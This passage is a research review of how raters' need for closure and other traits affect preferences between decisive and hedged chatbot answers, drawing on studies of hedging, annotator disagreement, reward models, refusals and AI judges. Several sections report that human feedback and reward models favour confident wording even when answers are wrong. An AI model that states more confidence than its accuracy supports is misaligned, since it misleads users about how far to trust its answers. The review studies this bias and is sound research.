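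First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system's answers and less likely to agree with them. Participants also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of the wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people think less of advisers who say they're "not sure" but don't mind uncertainty in the advice itself.

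Kim and colleagues measured how far people relied on the system, not which of two versions they would pick. A rater could agree with a hedged answer less often and still prefer it because it warned them about a shaky claim. AI search has also changed a lot since 2024, so the study is better evidence about wording than about how people feel about today's chatbots.

Later experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues confirmed that wording strongly influences what people believe (UC Irvine, 2025). People generally overestimated how accurate chatbots are. Phrases expressing low, medium or high uncertainty changed people's confidence in the answers and could help them judge accuracy better.

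Xu, Song and Lee came closer to measuring preference in a 2025 experiment with 156 people. Participants played Codenames, a word-association game, with advice from an AI that stated its suggestions plainly, hedged them, or expressed certainty about them. Plain advice produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not it was accurate.

The poor result for expressions of certainty is a problem for the formula used earlier, which assumes that each extra unit of decisiveness has the same effect. If people like plain statements best, "Harrisburg." could beat both "Most likely Harrisburg" and "Definitely Harrisburg, without any doubt." A study of need for closure should therefore include all three versions. High-closure raters might prefer a firmer statement than other people do, or they might dislike hedges more but find emphatic certainty as annoying as others do. Researchers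 couldn't distinguish these two possibilities with only two versions.

Showing uncertainty with numbers or colors has somewhat different effects from hedging phrases. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers and showed the AI's uncertainty in one of three ways, or not at all. A single score for the whole answer and separate scores for each step of the reasoning both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. When individual words were shaded by how uncertain they were, people agreed with the AI more often, possibly because shading a few words makes the rest look reliable. If so, a caveat about one detail might reassure a high-closure rater, while the same caveat about the whole answer might put them off.

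Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found no significant effect of expressed uncertainty. Their 606 Dutch participants watched a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency. Some learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% reliable, and some of these also saw each of its statements colored according to how certain it was. Trust was about the same in every group. But only about half to two thirds of those who received the reliability information said they had when asked, so many may not have taken it in. People who tended to trust AI in general trusted the chatbot more. This shows that a personal disposition can predict how people rate a chatbot, but not that it changes how they react to uncertainty.

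Together, these experiments make it plausible that people slightly prefer plain statements to first-person hedges, but they don't support treating all expressions of uncertainty as equivalent. A rater with a high need for closure might reject "I'm not sure, but most likely Harrisburg" and still accept "Probably Harrisburg (about 80% likely)."

### Predictions that still need testing

Li and colleagues expect people high in need for closure to want an assistant's uncertainty hidden. They also expect them to want an assistant to fill in missing details itself or ask for them all at once, rather than one at a time.

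The October 2026 benchmark measures how well an assistant learns a user's preferences over 99 simulated sessions. It didn't test either prediction, because it doesn't examine whether personality explains those preferences, and its four simulated users would be too few to reveal a correlation.

Preferences in the benchmark can depend on the situation. Each user has 14 preferences, and 18 of the 56 in total differ between work and personal life. The users are fictional, so this is little evidence of how often real people's preferences differ in this way. But real people could easily want a firm answer at work and a careful one about their own health, and a single closure score can't capture that.

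A study presented in Barcelona in May 2026 could provide more direct evidence. *How Information Quality Shapes Trust and Information-Seeking Behavior In AI Chatbot Interactions* (Unlutabak, Velioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia task in which an AI assistant gives clear or vague answers. The researchers plan to examine whether intolerance of uncertainty predicts how people react to the vague ones. The results would also be relevant to need for closure, which overlaps heavily with intolerance of uncertainty, at least in Rautu's American data. The conference abstract reports no results, and none appear to be public as of December 2026.

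Even a clear result from that study would need careful interpretation, because vague answers differ from hedged ones. "A city on the Susquehanna River" is vague about Pennsylvania's capital but expresses no doubt, while "Most likely Harrisburg" is specific but hedged. Raters could reasonably dislike the vague answer for being unhelpful, whatever their personality.

Researchers could run a better test fairly easily with the materials from the refusal experiment. Nahar and colleagues have published 36 questions, each with a true and a false answer that they checked. Researchers could write a hedged version of every answer and have raters choose between the versions in random order. Pairs of true answers that differ only in hedging would measure the preference for decisiveness, and pairs of equally firm answers that differ in truth would measure the preference for accuracy. With 36 hedging pairs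 per rater, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 290 raters to detect an interaction of 0.1, which is about half the number of people in the original experiment. Allowing for measurement error in the questionnaire would raise that number somewhat.

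## Rater traits and disagreement in annotation studies

Two raters who see the same pair of AI answers often choose differently. Personality could explain some of this disagreement, along with carelessness, vague instructions and differences in taste. A handful of studies have tested how well raters' traits predict their judgments. None measured need for closure, but they suggest how large an effect any one trait is likely to have. The effects are mostly small, and several reflect a general tendency to rate harshly or leniently, which cancels out when one person compares two answers.

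### Values, empathy and ratings of harm

In *PluriHarms*, 100 people from Prolific each rated 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. The requests ranged from innocent to clearly dangerous, with most in between. The raters also gave ten facts about themselves, such as their age, education and politics, and completed 21 psychological measures covering life values, moral judgment, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. The researchers condensed the 21 measures into three broad factors.

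Together, the ten facts and three factors explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings. Including interactions between traits raised this to 6.9%. For example, education strengthened the effect of a prosocial, open-minded outlook. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%.

The researchers point out that their design limits what rater traits can explain. They deliberately chose requests that differ a lot in harmfulness, so most of the variation is between requests rather than between raters. A rater's education is the same for all 150 requests, so it can't explain why a request for help sabotaging a reactor gets a higher rating than a harmless one. It can only help explain why some raters give higher ratings than others on average.

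A fairer test is therefore how much of the difference between raters' averages the traits explain. *PluriHarms* doesn't give this figure, but a reanalysis of the same data by Ghafouri and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Their test statistics imply that raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 14 points. Ratings from 0 to 100 can't have an overall standard deviation above 50, so differences between raters' averages make up at least 8% of the total variance. The traits then explain at most about 30% of those differences. If the overall standard deviation was 33 points, which is a more realistic guess, the traits explain about 13%.

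Even 13% may be too high, because with only 100 raters, thirteen random numbers attached to each person would explain about 13% of the differences between their averages by chance. The 2.3% could therefore be mostly coincidence. The analysis accounted for differences between requests, but apparently not for each rater having supplied 150 ratings, so it treated the evidence about traits as much stronger than it was. The 6.9% has the same problem, since it comes from 24 predictors that an algorithm selected from a longer list. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the traits predict the ratings of people left out of the analysis.

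Both percentages also measure only raters' harshness. A rater's trait, or a combination of two traits, has the same value for every request, so its effect would cancel out if the rater compared two requests.

The closest counterpart to the trait-by-feature interaction, g, is a separate analysis of whether traits changed the weight raters gave to particular kinds of harm. Several traits changed it slightly. For example, raters who leaned toward authority and power rather than universal benevolence gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children. The largest coefficients the researchers highlight are around 0.035. If these are standardized, each such interaction explains about 0.1% of the variance in ratings.

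Single judgments are so noisy that even useful effects explain very little of their variance. In the earlier worked example, a g of 0.2 would explain only about 1% of the variation in single choices between matched answers. By the same calculation, an effect that explains a tenth of a percent of the variation has a g of about 0.06. An effect that small would hardly matter unless raters were almost exactly indifferent and the developer then optimized heavily.

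### The Big Five and social media comments

Most research on rater personality uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness is probably the most relevant to need for closure. People who score low on it tend to be conventional and to like routine, which resembles the preferences for order and predictability that the closure scale measures.

In *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), 543 people in Britain and the United States each read 50 comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. They marked which of ten social functions each comment served, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or expressing conflict, and took a ten-item Big Five test. Their traits correlated only weakly with how often they used each label. More open people marked "knowledge" a little more often, and more conscientious people did the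 same with "support". The platform a comment came from had a much stronger effect on its labels.

The paper concludes that personality significantly predicts labels, which is hard to reconcile with its description of these correlations as exploratory and showing no strong linear relationship. The more cautious description seems fairer. A study of 543 people would probably have detected a correlation of 0.2, even after correcting for the number of tests. However, the personality test had only two items per trait, so measurement error will have shrunk the correlations somewhat. The raters also described comments without saying which ones they liked, so the result is only indirect evidence about preferences.

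### Personality types and preferred chatbots

Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects in *Personality Matters*. They asked 32 university students to work with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 on four tasks: analyzing loan data, writing poems, improving an email and identifying a lost city. The students didn't know which model they had. After each task, they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

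The researchers sorted the students into four types with the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire related to the Myers–Briggs test. "Rationals", described in the questionnaire as analytical problem-solvers, gave average ratings of 4.3 to GPT-4 and 3.7 to Claude. "Idealists", described as imaginative and driven by values, gave 3.6 to GPT-4 and 4.4 to Claude. The effect sizes (d) were 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations, and anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

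But each student used only one model, so each effect size compares four people with four other people. In groups that small, one unusually generous student can create a large effect. If each student counts once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.8 for the first effect and from about −0.1 to 3.0 for the second. Neither effect exceeds the roughly 1.7 needed for statistical significance. The contrast between the two types is stronger evidence, because their preferences went in opposite directions. Its p-value, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.02 before correcting for the selection of these two types from four.

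The typology is also a problem because psychologists generally treat personality as a matter of degree, while a typology can assign two people with almost identical scores to different types. Yunusov and colleagues acknowledge that personality lies on a spectrum and that the Keirsey test may be less precise than the Big Five. They chose it because it is easier to balance a sample across four types than across five continuous scales.

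Still, this study looked for differences in which chatbot people prefer, which is the right kind of effect to look for because it doesn't cancel out in a comparison as harshness does. The two models' average ratings were nearly identical, at 3.87 and 3.85, which is what a developer would see if opposite preferences canceled out in a mixed pool of raters. A larger study in which everyone used both models would be worth running. It would also need to identify what people were reacting to, since GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 differ in accuracy, tone and much else besides how firmly they answer.

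### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

The studies so far test what a particular trait predicts. Another approach is to measure how much raters' tastes differ for any reason, which puts an upper limit on how much a trait could explain.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of short stories by AI models. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length and the other from a model without that training. The students chose the better story overall and on five qualities, such as authenticity and engagement, and couldn't declare a tie.

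Two students judging the same pair of stories made the same choice 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.070. But the students weren't simply guessing, because one chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%, a much wider gap than chance would normally produce over 60 pairs.

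The researchers fitted 18 statistical models, one for each combination of three model matchups and six questions. Each estimated how much the students varied in their leaning toward the reasoning model, and how much the pairs varied in how strongly they favored it. The variance between students was larger in 12 of the 18. The median variance was 0.38 for students and 0.28 for pairs. On the log-odds scale, a variance of 0.38 means that if the average student is indifferent, a student one standard deviation above average picks the reasoning model's story 65% of the time, and one equally far below picks it 35%.

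This helps check the value of 0.25 guessed earlier for t² in the sample-size formula, where t² is the variation in raters' taste for decisiveness that need for closure doesn't explain. If the true value were 0.38, a study with 50 pairs per rater would need about 90 raters instead of 65 to detect a g of 0.2, and about 360 instead of 260 to detect a g of 0.1. But a variance estimated from seven readers is imprecise. The true value could be half as large or several times larger, and tastes in fiction may vary more than tastes in factual answers.

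The students also seemed to value different things. Some students' overall choices matched their answers about engagement and authenticity, while others' matched their answers about all five qualities fairly evenly. The researchers take this as a sign that the disagreement reflects real differences in judgment. That is plausible, but a student who already preferred one story may have marked it better on the other questions for that reason alone.

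The students disagreed so much partly because the stories were so similar in quality. In an earlier study that used the same five qualities on stories of more varied quality, averages of readers' ratings were much more reliable (0.60, against about 0.27 in this study). Raters could disagree about "Harrisburg." and "Most likely Harrisburg" for the same reason. As chatbots improve and obvious errors become rarer, raters may decide a growing share of pairs by taste, which would give their traits more influence. This study didn't measure any traits, so it doesn't show whether personality is behind the students' tastes.

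### Raters, items and task format

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement comes from the items, the raters or the task setup. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH data. Each student rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared them in pairs. Two students judged each item.

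Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of raters than on the items. Raters mostly disagreed about different items in the two formats, whereas inherently ambiguous items should produce disagreement in both. The correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and the overlap between the most contested items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

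The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With only two raters per item, whether they disagree is largely luck, so the correlation would be low even if some items were more ambiguous than others. When the paper varies the raters, it compares people with AI models, so it provides no evidence about differences between people.

When the study's researchers converted the separate ratings into preferences, a student's preference matched their own choice in the paired format 60% of the time. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time. Both figures count "no preference" as an answer. So a student's judgments differed between formats about as much as two students' judgments differed on the same pair. Some of the difference between formats must be ordinary inconsistency, but the researchers can't separate that from the effect of the format because nobody did the same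 task twice. Either way, this is another reason not to treat the single ratings in the refusal experiment as choices between pairs.

### Job appraisals and crowd work

Psychologists have studied the personalities of employee raters for much longer than those of annotators. According to *Personality and rater bias* (Diaz, 2024), a 2015 meta-analysis by Harari, Rudolph and Laginess found that raters' Big Five traits explained between 6% and 22% of the variance in job-performance ratings, well above the 2.3% in *PluriHarms*. One possible reason is that the *PluriHarms* requests varied widely in harmfulness, while most employees who keep their jobs perform reasonably well. When the things people rate are similar, differences between raters account for more of the variance in ratings.

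Most of this effect seems to be leniency, though. Lab Manager's *Supervisors' Personality Traits Can Have an Outsized Influence on Job Performance Appraisal* (2014) reports that the meta-analysis found agreeable supervisors give employees higher ratings. Diaz cites other studies that link agreeableness and extraversion to generous ratings. Because leniency cancels out in pairwise comparisons, the 6–22% is a poor guide to how much personality affects them.

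A trait's effect on ratings can also depend on the setting. In *The Impact of Rater Personality and Purpose of Appraisal on Performance Ratings*, Marmet (2015) found no significant overall effect of managers' personality on the ratings they gave, but the effects of four traits, including ambition and sociability, depended on the purpose of the appraisal. The effect of need for closure could likewise depend on the instructions raters receive.

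Crowd workers' accuracy can vary with their personality. In *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2012), Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling had 263 online workers judge whether book pages were relevant to a search topic, then compared their labels with existing ones that the researchers treated as correct. More open workers were more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), and so were more conscientious ones (0.21). Each trait explains roughly 5% of the variation in accuracy. If need for closure works the same way, high-closure raters would be worse at picking the better answer but would not particularly prefer firm answers. The results of the refusal experiment were close to this.

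Kazai and colleagues ran two versions of the job. One paid 50 cents per task, screened workers by their track record and included trick questions to catch careless ones. The other paid 25 cents and had few such checks. Personality predicted accuracy significantly only in the stricter version, which also attracted more open and more conscientious workers. A company can therefore change the personalities in its rater pool without meaning to by changing the pay or the entry requirements.

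| Evidence | What traits predicted | Likely effect on a choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| *PluriHarms*, overall ratings | Harshness | None, because it cancels out |
| *PluriHarms*, kinds of harm | Slightly different priorities | Possible, but small |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | Slightly different use of labels | Unclear, since nobody judged quality |
| Yunusov and colleagues | Which chatbot seemed more helpful | Possible, if the result replicates |
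| Job-performance ratings | Mostly leniency | Little, because leniency cancels out |
| Kazai and colleagues | Accuracy | A weaker preference for the better answer |

### How often raters repeat a choice

A trait lasts for years, so if it strongly affects a rater's choices, those choices should be fairly stable too. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choices 68% of the time overall, but the rate was 73.9% when they had first said that one answer was "much better" and 58.6% when they had said "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, that difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if weak preferences are less stable. Because of it, the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

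A rate of 68% is further above chance than it may seem, because someone answering at random would have repeated a choice only about 41% of the time. Chance is below 50% because the scale also let people call the answers about the same, which they did in 18% of the study's usable judgments. Leaving ties aside, people would match their earlier choices 68% of the time if they had an 80% chance of picking the answer they tended to prefer in each pair. An 80% chance reflects a real preference, but a single choice would still go against it one time in five.

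Raters' preferences about hedging are probably weak. Few people will think "Harrisburg." is much better than "Most likely Harrisburg, though I'm not completely certain", so the stability of their choices between the two may be closer to the figure for weak preferences.

Raters can have a stable trait even when their individual choices are unstable, because noise averages out over many pairs. If raters' tastes vary as much as in the story study, and each rater picks the decisive answer about 60% of the time, one choice would measure a rater's taste with a reliability of only about 0.08. Ten choices would give about 0.48, and fifty about 0.82, close to the reliability of the short closure scale. A dataset with one or two comparisons per rater can therefore look like pure noise even if every rater has a consistent taste.

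### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue, more radically, that some ratings don't reflect any preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. These people seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

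Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four categories of response: genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes, and measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task. People form constructed preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These preferences carry some information about the person, but they can change with the wording or the context.

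To illustrate these categories, they looked in the PRISM data for cases where one person rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

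These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers deliberately picked inconsistent ratings. Their figures for how often PRISM raters gave conflicting scores to very similar exchanges range from about 20% to 55%, depending on which pairs they counted. Some cases may also have better explanations. For instance, if the greeting appeared next to different replies each time, its score could reasonably depend on those replies.

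The effect of need for closure depends on whether raters have non-attitudes or construct preferences. Most people have probably never considered how firmly a chatbot should state the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. If they choose at random, the trait has no effect and their choices only add noise. But if they construct a preference, they base it on whatever comes to mind, which for a high-closure rater could be brief irritation at "I'm not completely certain". The trait might then affect choices only when the hedge is noticeable enough to provoke a reaction and other differences between the answers don't attract more attention.

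Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the results. In the *PluriHarms* data, they calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. In this data, including the less consistent raters therefore lowers the average harm rating and doesn't just add random noise.

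The finding that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped appears to combine two separate tests. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11, for a total of 28, or just under 19%. Removing the less consistent half therefore seems to flip about 11% of verdicts. That is still a lot, but some prompts must have been close to the threshold, and removing a random half of the raters might have flipped several of them too.

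The measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because the *PluriHarms* requests differ in severity even within a theme. A careful rater who gives mild and serious requests about self-harm different ratings could look less consistent than one who rates them all at 90.

Demographics and the three psychological factors explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a company couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by their traits. The result also makes it less likely that inconsistency just reflects a personality trait, though the study didn't measure need for closure.

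### Habits that persist

Other evidence suggests that raters do have lasting habits. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and had explained each judgment in writing. They trained a program to identify which of the four had made a given judgment. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers averaged 50 of one person's responses.

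The increase from 57% to 96% makes sense because a single response depends mostly on the sentences being judged, and a person's own habits become clearer over fifty responses. But a recognizable way of explaining judgments isn't the same as a stable preference between other people's answers. The program may also have relied partly on superficial features, such as the length of the explanations. With four people and no personality test, the study can't link these habits to a trait.

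However, the person who most often chose "neutral", the label for sentences that neither follow nor conflict, also used the most modal words, such as "might" and "could". This person seems comfortable leaving things open in both labels and writing, but this is only one person out of four, so it could easily be a coincidence.

Reading habits also differ between raters. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred 1,000 pairs of responses so that 300 raters had to uncover the text with their mouse as they read. Raters reread something in 54% of cases. They returned to the answer they chose more often than to the one they rejected (38% compared with 25%), possibly as a final check. Some raters went back much more often than others, and those who reread answers tended to agree more with other raters.

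This kind of tracking could help show whether high-closure raters choose firm answers because they decide quickly or because they prefer decisiveness. The theory of seizing predicts that these raters will reread less and settle sooner, regardless of which answer is more decisive. If they read both answers thoroughly and still choose the firm one, a preference for decisiveness is the better explanation. De Langis and colleagues also found that raters were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. A caveat in the last sentence may therefore have little effect on any rater's choice, which is another reason for experiments to vary the position of the hedge.

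## How decisive and hedged answers fare in preference datasets

In published preference datasets, raters slightly disfavor hedged answers. No study appears to have measured this by having people choose between equally correct answers, so part of the effect may be a sensible preference for correct answers. The tests that held the answer constant used reward models and AI judges, which also tend to mark down uncertainty. This evidence suggests that a, the weight an average rater gives to decisiveness in the earlier formula, is positive, but it provides no evidence about g, the part that varies with raters' need for closure.

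### Hedging phrases in chosen and rejected texts

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, including Anthropic's HH, for phrases that express uncertainty or stress certainty. Hedging phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

That is a small difference. Plain texts won between 52% and 55% of the time, depending on whether the 9% is a gap in percentage points or a relative difference, so a is about 0.1 to 0.2. In the worked example, need for closure mattered most when a was this close to zero. If a is 0.1 and g is 0.2, moving a pool's average need for closure from half a standard deviation below the mean to half above it raises the plain answer's win rate from 50% to 55%. If g is 0.06, which is closer to what the refusal and annotation studies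 suggest, the win rate rises only from 52% to 53%.

Raters also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, choosing them 9% more often than texts with phrases like "I'm 100% certain". They chose the emphatic texts 8% more often than hedged ones. If the phrases alone explained these results, raters should have chosen plain texts about 17% more often than hedged ones, but the difference was 9%, so the texts probably differed in other ways too. Models may also hedge more on questions they answer badly, in which case raters could be rejecting bad answers that happen to contain hedges. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so people may not have made all of its choices.

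Hedges were also so rare that at most 9.5% of pairs could have had a hedge in only one of the two responses. Only those pairs provide direct evidence about how raters judge hedging, however large the dataset is.

For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label which answer in each pair showed more of a given feature, then compared the labels with the votes. Their score is roughly wins minus losses per 100 comparisons.

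| Answer that, compared with the other, | Wins minus losses per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | +17 |
| is more verbose | +16 |
| is more factually correct | +11 |
| makes more confident statements | +10 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −5 |
| refuses to answer | −5 |

The score depends on how often the answers differ in how much uncertainty they admit, as well as on how much voters care. If one answer admitted more uncertainty in every pair, a score of −5 would mean that the answer admitting more won 47.5% of the time. If only a fifth of pairs differed in this way, the same score would mean that it won 37.5% of those pairs, which would be a much stronger dislike.

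These are correlations, and a confident answer may win because it is correct. Gemini's correctness labels don't fully solve this, because a confident tone may influence Gemini too.

The same analysis offers a little evidence on whether different kinds of raters value confidence differently, though it grouped human raters by expertise, not need for closure. Findeis and colleagues compared experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo in the MultiPref dataset. The groups differed most in how much they liked longer, better formatted and more formal answers. Confidence and admitted uncertainty weren't among the five features with the largest differences, so the groups' scores on each differed by no more than about 6 per 100 comparisons.

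### Assertive answers and missed errors

Raters may also prefer assertive answers because they overlook their errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves.

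| Hidden instruction about assertiveness | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. These error counts exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the models were told to be cautious. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

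The researchers' percentages are imprecise. They correspond to 14 errors in 57 authoritative answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so chance could explain the difference between the two rates. The main result is firmer. Crowdworkers found errors at a lower rate than the researchers did, by 22 percentage points for authoritative answers and 5 for cautious ones, and the difference between these two gaps is about twice its standard error.

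Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the quality ratings, but the question that measured it asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Good answers are often persuasive, so the correlation would be high even if raters didn't care about assertiveness.

The error rates are more relevant to need for closure. In the refusal experiment, people high in the trait distinguished less between true and false answers, and a confident tone could make this worse. The test proposed earlier, with firm and hedged versions of true and false answers, could show whether it does.

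### Reward models and stated confidence

Researchers can separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness by having a reward model score the same answer with different expressions of confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to each answer in pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favored the more confident copy.

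This preference is reasonable for good answers, but the models also showed it for rejected ones. Still, "Confidence: 2" at the end of an answer is an unusual hedge, and a reward model may score "Most likely Harrisburg" differently.

Zhou and colleagues tested how wording affects an open reward model's scores. The model came from the OpenAssistant project and was trained on the four datasets they had searched. On questions about capital cities, plain replies averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means the plain one should win over 99% of the time.

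Raters in the underlying datasets preferred plain texts far less strongly than the reward model's scores would suggest. This doesn't prove that the model exaggerated their preference, because a hedge takes up a much larger share of a one-line reply about a capital than of a long answer. The scores show that a modest preference in the full dataset can coexist with a very strong one on a narrow type of question.

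Leng and colleagues also reduced the bias without collecting new human judgments, by further training reward models to prefer high stated confidence on chosen answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones. With one Llama model, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of math problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

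Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the chatbot is training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores 1 point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

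Both methods assume that preferred answers deserve more confidence. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded firm, the correction would teach the chatbot to be confident in that answer too. Facts therefore still need to be checked, even after correcting how a chatbot states its confidence.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Refusals lose much more heavily than hedged answers. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. A program trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers sorted refusals into ethical ones, which cite safety or moral concerns, and technical ones, which cite a missing capability or missing information.

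| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win only 36% of the time partly because voters can declare a tie. Of the two categories, the technical one is closer to an admission of ignorance, but it mixes "I don't know" with statements like "I cannot access real-time legal databases", so it is a poor measure of how people treat a model that simply doesn't know something.

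Both types of refusal leave the user without an answer, so a desire for closure alone doesn't explain why ethical refusals do worse. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem moralizing or paternalistic. Voters were more favorable to refusals when they were detailed and addressed the request, or when the request was highly sensitive. The two types also follow different kinds of requests, which could account for some of the gap.

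Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with that last problem by comparing cases where a chatbot refused a request with cases where the same chatbot answered a nearly identical one. The study used logs from 15 models to measure how often users sent another message after each. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

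An annoyed user may write back to argue, so sending another message doesn't necessarily mean the user preferred the answer. The refusals also mostly concerned risky requests. But Kireyev points out that the method works for any feature that varies between answers to the same prompt, including hedging. The study's labels and code are public, so researchers could compare reactions to a model's firm and hedged answers without running a new experiment.

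None of this shows that people with a high need for closure judge refusals especially harshly, and Nahar and colleagues found no such pattern.

### AI judges and uncertainty

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the preference for confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested AI judges on answers with and without phrases that express certainty or uncertainty. All the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against such phrases, and more strongly against those expressing uncertainty. These judges are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it is a reason to test them.

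Chatbots used as judges could have picked up this bias from people, because developers train many of them partly on human preferences. In the GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that the original model and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while a version trained with human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges. That fits the idea that human feedback discourages hedging, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

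*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favorably than human users do, but found no such difference for technical refusals. This is probably because developers train chatbots to value safety, so a judge's preferences reflect company policy as well as raters' choices.

AI judges can also amplify preferences they share with human raters. On MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo's choices favored longer and better formatted answers more than the human experts' choices did. If a judge learns a bias against hedging, it may apply that bias to millions of comparisons, and recruiting different people afterward won't remove it. Researchers could test whether raters' need for closure affects a judge's choices by training copies of one model on choices from high- and low-closure raters, then having each copy compare the same matched answers.

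### Other causes of overconfident answers

Rating instructions could make a model overconfident even if none of its raters wants closure. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to count refusing a reasonable request as an error, but said that "a poor quality attempt" was acceptable. Under that rule, a bad guess avoids a penalty that an honest "I don't know" receives. Guidelines that reward complete answers could have the same effect, because an answer that leaves part of a question open looks incomplete.

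Haste is another possible explanation. The same crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error, and they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Even a patient person might miss a confidently stated mistake at that pace.

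The task format also matters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which raters couldn't declare two valid answers equal. The rule was meant to keep raters from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences. Under such a rule, a rater with no real preference could choose an answer out of slight irritation at the other's hedging.

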